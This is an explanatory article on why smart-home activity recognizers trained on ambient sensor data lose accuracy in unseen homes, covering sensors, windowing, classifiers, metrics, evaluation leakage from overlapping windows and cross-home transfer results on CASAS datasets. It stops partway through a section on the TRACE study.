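# Why smart-home activity recognizers fail outside the homes they were trained in

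## What a smart-home activity recognizer sees and learns

A smart-home activity recognizer is a program that infers what a resident is doing from a stretch of data from sensors in the home and returns a label, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. Most of the sensors are *ambient*, meaning they are mounted on a ceiling, door or appliance rather than worn, and their data usually doesn't show who set them off. Researchers like them because people dislike cameras in their homes and don't reliably keep wristbands on.

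Activity recognizers often score above 90% in the home that supplied their training data, but they score lower in other homes, often by a lot. Bouchabou, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, call a model learned in one house "hardly applicable in another". This is partly because the sensors record so little, and because much of what the program learns applies only to one particular set of sensors.

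### The sensors

The most common sensor is the passive infrared motion detector, which responds to moving body heat. CASAS, a Washington State University project whose public recordings most studies use, puts at least one detector with an all-round view in every room. Narrower detectors, each covering a circle about a metre across, hang over the bed, the sinks, the toilet and the favourite chair. Wuestney, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Using Indoor Movement Complexity in Smart Homes to Detect Frailty* that a detector sends ON when it registers movement, OFF when the movement ends or none has followed for 1.25 seconds, and nothing in between. The record gives the place and time of movement, but not who moved, how many people there were or what their hands were doing. Someone reading very still in an armchair produces the same record as an empty room.

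A door contact consists of a magnet and a switch, and it sends OPEN or CLOSE. Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2025) point out in *MuRAL* that "open" implies quite different intentions on a cabinet, a room door and a front door. Even on the front door it is ambiguous, since the resident may have gone out or be chatting to a neighbour on the step.

Temperature sensors near a cooker can detect cooking, but slowly. Alemdar, Ertan and colleagues describe a similar lag in *ARAS Human Activity Datasets in Multiple Homes with Multiple Residents*. They tried to detect showers with a humidity sensor, but the readings stayed high after the shower had ended, so they put a contact sensor on the shower door instead.

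A pressure mat under a mattress or cushion registers weight, so it can distinguish an occupied bed from an empty one, but not sleep from lying awake. A smart plug measures the power one appliance draws, which is often the best clue to what someone is doing. Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning*, note that being in the kitchen is consistent with both cooking and washing up, while a rise in the stove's power points to cooking. But a plug on the television can't distinguish a programme someone is watching from one left on for company.

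Research homes have far more of these sensors than ordinary homes. Bouchabou and colleagues list recordings with 12 to 236 sensors, and they think it unrealistic to expect a contact sensor on a kitchen cabinet in a normal house.

### From events to a label

Each message is a *sensor event*, which consists of a time, a sensor and a change of state. Here is an invented stream from a home with one resident and five sensors. The resident gets up, puts porridge on the stove and takes a pill while it cooks.

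| No. | Time | Sensor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 07:42:05 | bedroom motion | ON |
| 2 | 07:42:12 | bedroom motion | OFF |
| 3 | 07:42:20 | kitchen motion | ON |
| 4 | 07:42:27 | fridge door | OPEN |
| 5 | 07:42:35 | fridge door | CLOSE |
| 6 | 07:42:50 | stove plug | ON |
| 7 | 07:43:04 | kitchen motion | OFF |
| 8 | 07:46:31 | kitchen motion | ON |
| 9 | 07:46:40 | medicine cabinet | OPEN |
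| 10 | 07:46:52 | medicine cabinet | CLOSE |

Real streams are messier. An extract in *Smart home-assisted anomaly detection system for older adults* has eleven messages in about ten seconds, during which the label changes from dressing to "Other" to personal hygiene.

The program first cuts the stream into *windows*, the pieces it will label. One option is a fixed span of time, often 60 seconds. In the example, the minute from 07:42 holds six events, the next minute holds one, and the two after that hold none, although she is cooking throughout. Another option is a fixed number of events. Bouchabou and colleagues say 20 to 30 is usual, while *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Thukral, Dhekane and colleagues, 2024) uses 100. The third option is to cut where one activity ends and the next begins. Each window then holds a single activity, but nobody knows those boundaries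 in advance in a live system.

In this example, each window holds six events. The next step turns each window into *features*, the numbers the classifier works on. The baseline features are the number of events from each sensor, the time of the first event, the time of the last and the duration, so five sensors give eight numbers. For events 3 to 8, the counts are 0 for bedroom motion, 3 for kitchen motion, 2 for the fridge, 1 for the stove plug and 0 for the medicine cabinet. The times are 07:42:20 and 07:46:31, and the duration is 251 seconds. A classifier trained on this home would probably label this window "cooking".

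When the window moves along by one event, it covers events 4 to 9. A window usually takes the label of its last event, so the correct label is now "taking medicine", even though five of the six events come from cooking.

### Four kinds of classifier

*Naive Bayes* asks how common each activity is, and how often each clue turns up during it. It then multiplies these proportions together as if the clues were independent:

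$$P(a \mid x) \propto P(a)\prod_i P(x_i \mid a)$$

where $a$ is an activity and the $x_i$ are the features. Suppose that in the training data 30% of windows are cooking and 3% are taking medicine. The stove plug appears in 80% of cooking windows and 10% of medicine windows, the cabinet in 5% and 95%. For events 4 to 9, which contain both clues, cooking scores 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.012 and medicine scores 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.00285. Cooking wins by about four to one. The cabinet was strong evidence, but taking medicine is so rare that the evidence wasn't enough.

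The *hidden Markov model* (HMM) adds a memory of one step. It treats the activity as a hidden state that may change from each window to the next, and training fills in two tables: how often each activity follows each other activity, and how often each sensor pattern occurs during each activity. The program then looks for the sequence of activities that maximizes

$$\prod_t P(a_t \mid a_{t-1})\,P(x_t \mid a_t)$$

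If the resident usually took a pill after breakfast during the training weeks, the first table may recover the label that naive Bayes missed, but it won't for a resident who takes her pills at bedtime.

A *conditional random field* (CRF) also labels whole sequences, but it doesn't try to describe how activities produce events. It goes straight to the probability of the labels given the events:

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\Big(\sum_t\sum_k w_k f_k(a_{t-1},a_t,x,t)\Big)$$

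Each $f_k$ is a clue, for instance "the stove plug came on recently and the label is cooking". Each $w_k$ is the clue's weight, learned in training, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Clues may overlap, so the designer can include the time of day, the last three sensors and the previous activity without assuming they are independent.

A *recurrent network* processes the events one at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. A last layer turns the final state into a probability for every activity. Recurrent networks don't need hand-designed features. Simpler ones lose information about early events in a long window, so the most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has learned gates that control what the hidden state keeps and drops. DeepCASAS, the baseline in many studies, is an LSTM. In the comparisons that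 Bouchabou and colleagues review, LSTMs beat naive Bayes, HMMs and CRFs, but were not significantly better than decision trees and support vector machines, two older general-purpose methods.

Thukral and colleagues observe that recurrent activity recognizers turn an event such as "motion sensor ON" into an arbitrary integer that doesn't indicate the room or the type of sensor. If the integer is 17, the network has to learn what 17 means from labelled days in that home, and in the next home 17 may mean the garage door. Count features have the same problem because each position in the list stands for one particular device.

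### Who supplies the labels

All four methods learn from examples labeled with the correct activity, and the resident usually supplies the labels. In an early MIT recording, a handheld computer beeped every 15 minutes and prompted the person to report what they were doing. People left out short activities and picked wrong labels, so the researchers had to correct the record afterwards using the sensor data. Van Kasteren's volunteers in Amsterdam spoke into a Bluetooth headset and kept a diary.

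Alemdar and colleagues placed screens around two homes and asked residents to mark the start of each activity, choosing the dominant one when two overlapped. The software recorded each activity as lasting until the next mark. This yielded 60 to 100 labels a day. The team calls this labeling the most tedious part of the exercise for the residents.

Labeling from video means residents don't have to label their own activities. Arrotta, Bettini and Civitarese, in *The MARBLE dataset*, had a second team label activities live from camera feeds, and for MuRAL a single annotator labeled the footage afterwards. Filming is fine in a laboratory, but few people would accept it at home.

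Labels also contain errors. Bouchabou and colleagues show part of the CASAS recording from the Milan home in which the resident stops reading and goes to the kitchen, but the labels for the end of reading and the start of kitchen activity are missing. A recognizer that correctly detected this change would be scored as wrong.

The hardware is cheap compared with labelling. *The Light Node Communication Framework* puts the price of the CASAS kit at $2,765 and its installation time at about an hour. According to *In-Home Activity Recognition*, labelling is expensive, slow and intrusive, and conventional models need it again at every new site. This is why people want to use a model trained in one home (the *source home*) in another (the *target home*).

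### The public recordings

Because labels cost so much, researchers keep returning to the same few recordings.

| Recording | Residents | Ambient sensors | Length | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba (CASAS) | 1 | motion, door, temperature | November 2010 to June 2011 | natural |
| Milan (CASAS) | 1 | motion, door, temperature | months | natural |
| Cairo (CASAS) | 2 | motion, temperature | months | natural |
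| Kyoto7 (CASAS) | 2 | motion, door, temperature, items, light switches, burner and taps | months | natural |
| van Kasteren (3 homes) | 1 each | 14–21, all on/off | 12 to 28 days each | natural |
| ARAS (2 homes) | 2 each | 20, all on/off | 30 days each | natural |
| MARBLE (laboratory) | 1, 2 or 4 | 16: contacts, mats, plugs | about 16 hours | scripted order |
| MuRAL (laboratory flat) | 2 to 4 | 23: motion, contacts, plugs | 21 sessions of about an hour | assigned roles, no script |

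For the CASAS homes, Bouchabou and colleagues give a range of two to eight months. The description "one resident" is not strictly accurate for the Aruba home. *Dynamic Segmentation of Sensor Events for Real-Time Human Activity Recognition* records that the woman there had regular visits from her children and grandchildren. The sensors could not separate their movements from hers.

The laboratory recordings have better labels, but the behaviour in them is less natural. The MARBLE team shortened activities because volunteers' time was limited, and the average stretch of "eating" lasts 28 seconds. MuRAL's participants pretended to shower. They also had to push each dining chair back after use, because the flat had contact sensors on the chairs instead of pressure mats. A model trained on such data also learns these habits.

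Natural recordings have a different problem because people do some activities far more often than others. Aruba contains 1,606 instances of meal preparation, 65 of washing dishes and 33 of housekeeping. Much of each recording has no named activity and goes under "Other", and keeping or deleting that class changes a study's score.

### Accuracy, weighted F1 and macro F1

*Accuracy* is the share of windows that get the right label. It can hide a complete failure on a rare activity. Suppose a test has 700 windows of relaxing, 280 of cooking and 20 of taking medicine. If the recognizer labels all the relaxing and cooking windows correctly but labels every medicine window "cooking", its accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%.

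F1 looks at one activity at a time. *Precision* is the share of windows given a label that deserved it, *recall* is the share of windows deserving a label that got it, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Relaxing scores 1. Cooking has a recall of 1 and a precision of 280/300, which gives an F1 of 0.966. Medicine scores 0.

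*Weighted F1* averages these scores, weighting each activity by how common it is: 0.70 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.966 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.970. *Macro F1* counts each activity equally: (1 + 0.966 + 0)/3 = 0.655. The same recognizer therefore scores 98%, 97% or 66% depending on the metric, and only the 66% suggests that it never detected the medicine activity.

Bouchabou and colleagues recommend weighted F1 for unbalanced data. That seems wrong for this purpose, because weighting each activity by its frequency lets common activities dominate the score. Their other suggestion, balanced accuracy, averages recall over the activities and exposes the failure, with a score of 67% here. Thukral and colleagues report accuracy and weighted F1, in line with earlier work, so many published comparisons provide little information about rare activities.

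The gap also appears in real data. In *Accurate activity recognition in a home setting*, Van Kasteren, Noulas and colleagues (2008) reported that their models labelled 95.6% of time slices correctly but averaged 79.4% accuracy across activities. Both figures come from a single home. The way a study splits one home's data between training and testing can raise such figures further.

### What the output is for

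Much of the interest is in older people who live alone. Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns activity labels into cooking time, meal times and night-time bathroom visits, and uses these to predict a decline in someone's ability to cope. Other systems check how a person prepares meals for early signs of cognitive impairment. Some health uses don't need labels. Wuestney and colleagues used the irregularity of the raw event stream to follow frailty in eleven older adults, and found a clear link in three.

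Some smart-home software also responds to the activities it recognizes. *Activity Learning as a Foundation for Security Monitoring in Smart Homes* describes a cycle in which software identifies what residents are doing, assesses their well-being and then acts for their safety, security or comfort. The same activity labels can be used to control heating and lighting.

The consequences of a mistake depend on the use. If the recognizer mistakes reading for sleep, the lights go off and somebody has to wave an arm to turn them back on. After a fall, even a correct label is of little use if it arrives twenty minutes late. A nurse relying on the recognizer with 98% accuracy would get a report every evening that the resident had skipped her pills. After a few weeks of false alarms, the nurse would probably stop checking and would then miss the evening when the resident really had skipped them.

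## How testing inside one home inflates accuracy

A published score of 95% from a within-home test, where the training and test data come from the same home, often doesn't justify expecting the recognizer to label about 95% of the next week correctly in that home. Researchers often include near-copies of the test windows in the training data. They also cut windows at the true start and end of each activity, which aren't available to a live system, and they shuffle the days, so the model trains on days after the test as well as before it. Each of the first two practices can add more than 20 points to a score, but the effect of the third is less clear.

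### Near-copies in the training data

If a sliding window holds $L$ events and moves forward by $s$ events at a time, two neighbouring windows share this fraction of their events:

$$\frac{L-s}{L}$$

In the porridge example, neighbouring windows of six events with a step of one share five of their six events, or 83%. With $L = 100$ and $s = 1$, neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 events, and windows ten steps apart still share 90.

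Suppose a researcher shuffles the windows and puts 80% of them in the training set and 20% in the test set. The chance that both of a test window's immediate neighbours also land in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test windows have at least one neighbour in the training set that shares 99 of their 100 events. Each window also overlaps with 198 others, and about 158 of those end up in the training set.

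Neighbouring windows also usually share a label. *Fully Convolutional Network Bootstrapped by Word Encoding and Embedding for Activity Recognition* (Bouchabou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a labelled activity in the Milan recording lasts 87 events on average, so the label changes only about once in 87 steps. A program that copied the label of the most similar training window could score close to 99% without learning anything about how cooking looks on a different day.

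In a 2020 paper, researchers cut each labelled activity in the Aruba and Milan recordings into windows of 25 to 100 events with a step of one, shuffled the windows, and used 70% for training and 30% for testing. The shuffle mainly made the test easier, though the researchers wrote that it "helps the algorithm to get a better generalization". Every window came from inside a single activity, so windows that shared an event also shared a label, and copying the label of an overlapping training window would always have given the right answer. *Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) gives the resulting F1 scores as 99% to 100% on Aruba and above 94% on Milan.

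The 2020 test was stricter than most in one respect, because the team kept the "Other" class, which many researchers delete even though it makes up 45% to 50% of the two recordings. In a 2021 survey, Bouchabou and colleagues warned against randomly splitting strongly overlapping windows, because the training and test sets "would look too similar".

If near-copies raise the scores, then less overlap between windows should lower them. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, found this in an unrelated task, locating a phone in a mine from the magnetic field. With windows of 700 readings, increasing the step between window starts from 2 readings to 100 cut the overlap from 99.7% to 85.7% and lowered precision under random splitting by a median of about 26 points. Some of that loss may have come from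 having less training data, since the larger step yields only a fiftieth as many windows.

### Keeping each day's windows together

Tello and colleagues measured the inflation in a smart home by training the same kind of model on the same recording and changing only how they split it into training and test data. They used the Milan recording, from a home with 28 motion detectors, three door contacts and two temperature sensors. They cut it into windows of 30 events, each starting one event after the last. The features included a weighted count for each sensor, the hour and the day of the week. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

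The first run shuffled the windows and held out 20% for testing. The second grouped the windows by date, so each day's windows went entirely to training or entirely to testing.

| Milan | Random windows | Grouped by day |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 92.91% | 60.06% |
| Weighted F1 | 95.17% | 56.64% |
| Accuracy on "Other" | 94% | 32% |
| Accuracy on master bathroom and on master bedroom activity | 94% | below 61% |
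| Accuracy on morning and on evening medicines | above 72% | below 23% |

The random split gave a higher F1 for all sixteen activities. The two medicine activities take place in the same room and set off the same sensors, so they are hard to tell apart on a new day. Under the random split, the model had already trained on windows from the same occasion, which made the task easier. F1 fell furthest for "Other", probably because it covers several kinds of behaviour, so a model can learn little about it beyond the particular stretches in the training set. "Other" also makes up 32.8% of this data, so its fall pulled weighted F1 below balanced accuracy.

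Overlap doesn't account for the whole drop of 33 points in balanced accuracy. Tello and colleagues point out that information can leak between windows that share no events. Someone who reads for an hour, for example, produces many windows that look alike. Grouping by day removes both the shared events and the similarity between windows from the same day, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also covers only one home and one classifier, and the gap could be smaller or larger elsewhere. Still, with a gap this large, a system that looks ready for use can be wrong about four times in ten.

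Tello and colleagues list 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits. Most used wearable sensors, but the list includes a second CASAS study, by Gómez Ramos and colleagues, who joined windows in pairs before shuffling to preserve their order. This didn't help much, because one pair could still go to training and the next to testing. The score was again above 95%. A reviewer who has just read papers reporting 95% will not be impressed by 57%, and Tello and colleagues worry that such high scores make honest work harder to publish.

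The inflation also appears with wearables. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (Pebrianto, 2026) found that splitting data randomly, rather than keeping each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, raised macro F1 by 3.3 points on one dataset and 9.3 on another.

Some recent smart-home studies avoid the problem. *TRACE* (2026) holds out continuous blocks of time in the two homes of one dataset, because adjacent windows are highly correlated. *DISCOVER* (2025) cuts the 433,665 sensor readings from Milan into windows of 20 events with a step of one, trains on a random tenth of them, and holds out whole days for testing. If it didn't hold out whole days, each test window would still overlap with about four training windows, even with only a tenth of the windows used for training.

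### The same models in three tests

Grouping by day deals with the near-copies, but a model can still be trained on days later than the ones it is tested on, and researchers can still cut windows at the true activity boundaries. *LastAct* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran six models through three within-home tests that help to separate these effects.

Their *stratified* test takes one window from the start of each labelled activity and pads it with zeros if the activity is too short to fill it. It then shuffles the activities and divides them into three parts with a similar mix of labels. Since each activity supplies only one window, no two windows share events, so these scores avoid the overlap problem. They are far below 95% partly for that reason and partly because they are macro F1 scores, which drop when the recognizer fails on rare activities.

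The *chronological* test also cuts windows at the true boundaries, but it trains the model on the first 60% of days, tunes it on the next 20%, and tests it on the last 20%.

The *raw-stream* test keeps the same order of days but removes the activity boundaries. A window of 100 events slides along the test days one event at a time, and the model predicts the latest activity in each window. Training still uses windows from inside single activities, taken every 50 events.

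The table gives macro F1 in per cent for three of the models. DeepCASAS is the usual recurrent baseline. TDOST, from Thukral and colleagues, turns sensor events into English sentences before classifying them. LastAct draws the events on a floor plan and estimates where in the window the latest activity began. Its stratified scores come from the classifier alone, without that estimate. Orange is a flat with many more kinds of sensor than the three CASAS homes.

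| Home | Model | Stratified | Chronological | Raw stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | DeepCASAS | 61.8 | 59.8 | 36.7 |
| Milan | TDOST | 73.7 | 63.4 | 34.9 |
| Milan | LastAct | 71.5 | 62.3 | 40.1 |
| Aruba | DeepCASAS | 60.3 | 63.0 | 38.6 |
| Aruba | TDOST | 75.3 | 71.9 | 36.5 |
| Aruba | LastAct | 76.0 | 70.3 | 44.6 |
| Kyoto7 | DeepCASAS | 46.4 | 53.9 | 41.0 |
| Kyoto7 | TDOST | 57.3 | 60.1 | 42.5 |
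| Kyoto7 | LastAct | 68.2 | 66.9 | 48.6 |
| Orange | DeepCASAS | 24.5 | 54.5 | 40.9 |
| Orange | TDOST | 79.0 | 88.4 | 63.1 |
| Orange | LastAct | 74.0 | 72.8 | 72.9 |

### Shuffled days

In principle, shuffling days should make a test easier. If the resident moves her armchair in March or starts going to bed later, shuffling puts days from both before and after the change in the training data. A system installed in January would not have been trained on the later days. A shuffled test therefore can't detect this kind of change, known as concept drift.

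The results only partly fit this principle. On Milan, all three models score 2 to 10 points lower on future days. But in five of the twelve rows, the chronological score is higher than the stratified one. On Aruba, a fourth model, CPC, which first trains on unlabelled events, rises from 74.3% on the stratified split to 83.4% on the chronological one.

This comparison can't show that later days are easier to recognize than earlier ones, or reliably measure the effect of shuffling days, because the two tests differ in other ways. The chronological test trains on 60% of the days, whereas the stratified one trains on about 53% of the activities. The chronological test's macro F1 also leaves out any activity that doesn't occur in the test days. In Aruba, only ten of the eleven activities occur in the last fifth of the recording, and the missing one, housekeeping, is rare and so likely to be hard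 to recognize. Orange has only 61 activity windows in its test period, so a few unusually easy or hard days can change the average a lot.

There is also a reasonable argument for picking test days at random. *DISCOVER* does so because in some recordings the last fifth of the days falls at an unusual time of year. A single chronological split tests only one season, so the result may be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

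### Boundaries that a live system doesn't have

The drop from the chronological test to the raw stream is much more consistent. Eleven of the twelve scores fall, by 13 to 35 points, and on Milan and Aruba every model loses at least 22.

Part of the reason is that a sliding window often spans two activities. Only 44% of the raw-stream windows in the Milan and Aruba datasets fall within a single labelled activity. On Milan, DeepCASAS scores 62.8% on these single-activity windows but 8.5% on windows where the latest activity accounts for at most a fifth of the events.

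This can't be the full explanation, because 94% of the windows on Orange each lie within a single activity and TDOST still loses 25 points. Cutting at the true boundary also means every test window begins where an activity begins, and the start of an activity can look different from its middle. For example, someone who works at a desk first walks to it, then makes small movements in one spot for hours. Liu and colleagues tested this by training their models only on the first 100 events of each activity and then running them on the raw stream. On Orange, LastAct scored 25.1%, compared with 72.9% when its training windows came from throughout each activity.

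The model can probably also infer from the added zeros how short an activity will be, which a live system can't know while the activity is still going on. In Milan, 37% of activities have fewer than 30 events, so a window of 100 contains more than 70 zeros for each of them.

Rare activities are also harder to recognize in the raw stream because long activities supply so many windows. The Milan test days yield 33,311 windows of kitchen activity and 535 of morning medicines. A model that mislabels 2% of the kitchen windows as medicines produces about 666 false reports, more than the 535 real ones. All six models score zero on evening medicines, and five also score zero on morning medicines, where LastAct reaches 0.2%. With a random split of the same home, Tello and colleagues' random forest recognized both medicine activities more than 72% of the time.

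Even the raw-stream test is easier than real use in one way, because it has no "Other" class. If the resident finishes cooking and starts something that nobody labelled, "cooking" remains the correct answer while the window contains a cooking event. Tello and colleagues included "Other", and their model's performance fell most on that class, but they didn't keep the days in order. An installed recognizer would have to handle future days, without activity boundaries, and with unlabelled behaviour counted as its own class, but neither study tests all three conditions together.

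Overlap among the test windows makes the test look bigger than it is, though it doesn't put near-copies in the training set. With a step of one, Milan's test days yield 84,044 windows, and with a step of 100 they yield 841, covering essentially the same events. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) argues, for wearable sensors, that a margin of error that treats every overlapping window as an independent test is unjustified, even if the training and test data come from different people.

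### Choosing a test

Each way of splitting the data is suited to a different question.

| Test | What it can estimate |
|---|---|
| Random overlapping windows | How well a model fills small gaps in a recording it has mostly seen |
| Random whole activities | How well it labels activities that someone has already cut out |
| Whole days held out at random | How well it labels an ordinary day missing from the recording |
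| Chronological, with true boundaries | How well a model trained on past days labels cut-out activities on later ones |
| Chronological, raw stream | How well it would follow the resident live, in the same home |

None of them estimates how the model would do in another home, which takes a leave-one-home-out test.

In their survey, Bouchabou and colleagues consider random splits suitable for offline work on whole activities, provided it's reasonable to treat those activities as independent. For example, a researcher who wants a program to name the activities in a year of recordings, with the start and end of each already marked, doesn't need to simulate a live system. Stratified random splits also guarantee that rare activities appear in both training and testing, which a chronological split can't.

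The survey also describes a compromise from Aminikhanghahi and colleagues, who train a recognizer on four consecutive days, test it on the next two, then move the start forward by one day and repeat. This keeps the days in order and leaves little time for habits to change, but the training set is very small. Aruba's 33 instances of housekeeping are spread over 219 days, so many four-day stretches would contain none.

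The case for reporting results from random splits of overlapping windows is much weaker. Platte and colleagues would still report them, but only as an upper bound and with the amount of overlap stated. That seems right, and it would add one line to a table.

Inflation may not affect all models equally, so inflated scores can mislead even when the aim is only to compare models. Platte and colleagues found that the ranking of input formats under a random split didn't predict their ranking on new devices and new people. The ranking of smart-home models also depends on the test, even without overlapping windows. On Milan, DeepCASAS ranks last of the six models in the stratified test and second in the raw stream.

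## How far accuracy falls in an unseen home

In tests on the CASAS recordings, activity recognizers label roughly half of activities correctly in a home they weren't trained in, compared with about 75% to 85% in the home they were trained in. The drop ranges from about 20 percentage points between some pairs of homes to nearly 60 between others. Part of it may come from inflated within-home scores rather than from the new home.

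### What counts as unseen

A leave-one-home-out test trains a model on all the homes but one, tests it on the remaining home, and repeats this until every home has been the test home. This keeps near-copies of the test data out of the training data. Platte and colleagues point out that when they split data by device or by person, no two overlapping windows can fall on opposite sides of the split, and the same is true when data is split by home.

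A simpler evaluation trains a model on one home and tests it on another. Four homes give twelve such train-test pairs, but each model sees data from only one household, so it is less likely to learn general patterns of an activity such as cooking.

Either test can be easier than it sounds, because the training data may include an older recording from the same home, or the model may get unlabelled data or even a few labelled days from the target home. These are reasonable things to try, but the result then doesn't show how accurate a recognizer would be on its first day in a home nobody had recorded.

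The homes also need a common set of labels. The Milan recording has "kitchen activity" where Aruba has "meal preparation" and "wash dishes", so researchers have to merge or drop labels before they can compare the two homes. This leaves fewer labels, which usually makes the test easier.

### Cook's eleven datasets

*Learning Setting-Generalized Activity Models for Smart Spaces* (Cook, 2010) first relabelled each sensor by the room it was in, so detectors over the stove and the kitchen sink both became "kitchen". This gives every home the same sensor labels, but it discards positions that could help to distinguish cooking from washing up. The study then left out each of eleven CASAS datasets in turn.

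Cook used naive Bayes, a hidden Markov model and a conditional random field as base classifiers. The table compares within-home accuracy, using naive Bayes, with accuracy on the same dataset when it was left out of training.

| Dataset | Within-home | Left out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch1 | 92.91% | 67.75% | 25.2 |
| Milan | 76.65% | 53.39% | 23.3 |
| Kyoto2 | 63.98% | 33.20% | 30.8 |
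| Average of all eleven | about 76% | about 48% | about 28 |

Bosch1 scored higher when it was left out of training than Kyoto2 did with its own training data. So a low score in a new home doesn't necessarily mean that the model transferred badly, because the home may just be hard. A left-out score is weak evidence about transfer without a within-home score for comparison.

Cook then tried to raise the scores on the left-out homes in two steps. One was an ensemble, which combines the three classifiers' outputs so that one can make up for another's errors. The other was self-training, in which the model labels data from the new home and then trains on those labels. This lets it pick up some of the new home's patterns without anyone labeling the data. It can also lower accuracy, because a model that labels quiet reading as sleep will then train on that error.

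With both steps, average accuracy in the left-out homes rose to about 73%, only a few points below the within-home average. At face value, this would mean Cook had nearly solved the problem in 2010.

There is good reason to doubt that, because the eleven datasets come from only seven testbeds, the instrumented homes in which CASAS made the recordings. Four datasets come from the Kyoto testbed and two from Tulum. When Cook left out a dataset from either home, the training data still included that home's other recordings. Only five of the eleven tests therefore used a home that was absent from training.

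Two of the Kyoto datasets also scored exactly 100%. Perfect accuracy would be remarkable even in a within-home test. Removing these two scores lowers the average to about 67%:

$$\frac{11 \times 73 - 2 \times 100}{9} = 67$$

That is well above 48%, so the extra steps probably helped. But the 48% is an average over all eleven datasets, and a fair comparison would need the starting average for the same nine.

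Having the same testbed in training also may not explain the perfect scores. Kyoto2 scored only 33.20% before the extra steps, even though its training data included three other Kyoto datasets. Recordings from one flat can differ in their residents and activities, so a shared floor plan may not be enough for a high score. The simplest way to find out would be to repeat the test leaving out one whole testbed at a time, which would give seven scores instead of eleven.

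### DeepCASAS from home to home

As a baseline for TDOST, Thukral and colleagues ran DeepCASAS on every pairing of four CASAS homes. The table gives its accuracy, with training homes in the rows and test homes in the columns. The within-home scores are in bold on the diagonal.

| Trained on | Aruba | Milan | Cairo | Kyoto7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | **96.50%** | 50.47% | 50.94% | 34.55% |
| Milan | 37.38% | **89.32%** | 34.55% | 39.24% |
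| Cairo | 65.85% | 68.94% | **85.85%** | 53.83% |
| Kyoto7 | 39.62% | 62.59% | 49.18% | **73.44%** |

Models score an average of 86% in the home they were trained in and 49% across the twelve transfers to another home, a drop of 37 points. Compared with a model trained in the test home itself, the smallest drop is about 20 points, for a model trained on Cairo and tested on Kyoto7. The largest is 59 points, for a model trained on Milan and tested on Aruba.

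That largest drop is surprising because Aruba and Milan are both single-storey homes with one resident, two bedrooms and the same three types of sensor, and they have the two largest recordings of the four. Cairo is a three-storey house with two residents and far less data, yet the model trained there does much better in both Aruba and Milan.

This probably reflects how common the "Other" label is, rather than Cairo being a better place to learn about daily life. Each transfer test uses only the labels that the two homes share. Cairo and Kyoto7 share only four: sleep, work, going from bed to toilet, and "Other". In the Cairo training data for this test, 748 of the 936 examples are "Other". A model trained on this data will predict "Other" very often, which raises its accuracy in a home where "Other" is common. By the published counts, "Other" makes up about 80% of the Aruba examples whose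 labels Cairo shares, so always predicting "Other" would give higher accuracy than the 65.85% in the table.

The within-home results on the table's diagonal aren't strictly comparable with the transfer results in the rest of the table. The within-home tests use each home's whole list of common activities, while the transfer tests use only shared labels and so often include fewer activities. This makes the transfer tests easier, and the drop in accuracy looks smaller than it would with identical labels.

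The amount of training data varies too. The published table lists 477 named activities for Kyoto7 and 12,831 labelled stretches for Aruba, including "Other". A model trained on Kyoto7 may do badly in Aruba partly because it had so few examples. A model trained on only 477 examples from Aruba might also do badly there.

### Splitting the drop into inflation and real shift

Suppose a published within-home score is $W$, a within-home score without leakage would be $W^*$, and the score of a model trained elsewhere is $T$. The published drop then has two parts:

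$$W - T = (W - W^*) + (W^* - T)$$

The difference $W - W^*$ is inflation that would disappear if the researchers tested properly, even if the model stayed in the same home. The difference $W^* - T$ is the accuracy actually lost by using a model from another home.

Keeping each day's windows together lowered Tello and colleagues' balanced accuracy on Milan from 93% to 60%. If a model trained in another home scored 40% on the same data, an invented figure, the published drop would be 53 points. Inflation in the original score would account for 33 of those points, and the change of home for only 20. Someone who saw only the 93% and the 40% might spend years on better transfer methods trying to recover the 33 points of inflation.

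To separate the two parts properly, a researcher could take the last few weeks of the target home's recording and set aside a random half of the windows as the test set. Three copies of the same model would then label this test set:

1. A copy trained on random windows from the whole target recording, including the other half of the test weeks, which gives $W$.
2. A copy trained only on earlier weeks in the target home, which gives $W^*$.
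3. A copy trained only on other homes, which gives $T$.

All three copies would need the same labels, metric and number of training examples. Otherwise, differences in their scores would partly reflect those factors. Repeating the test with several target homes and at different times of year would also help, because concept drift, which is unrelated to moving to another home, can also lower the second copy's score.

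Inflation probably explains much less of the DeepCASAS drop than it does in the Milan example. Thukral and colleagues shuffled their data, but Liu and colleagues describe the method as using only the first 100 events of each activity, so heavily overlapping windows shouldn't be an issue. In Liu and colleagues' tests, moving from shuffled activities to future days changed DeepCASAS's macro F1 by less than 3 points on Milan and Aruba. Inflation of that size would explain little of a 59-point drop, though it could be larger in Thukral and colleagues' scores because they kept the "Other" class.

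Thukral and colleagues also cut their windows at the known start of each activity, which probably raises both the within-home and transfer scores. Liu and colleagues tested DeepCASAS on windows that mostly also contained events from before the current activity, and it labelled only 42.68% of them correctly in Milan, even though it was trained there. That is lower than the 50.47% it scored in Milan after training on Aruba, using Thukral and colleagues' windows. The two studies use different labels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the transfer scores in the table are also too high, because a recognizer in a new home would have to handle windows with mixed activities as well as an unfamiliar home.

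### A cleaner comparison

*TRACE* comes closer to the experiment described above. It holds out 20-day blocks in each CASAS home, so near-copies can occur only at the edges of the blocks. It also runs sliding windows over the sensor stream and scores them by the share of the observation period that gets the right label.

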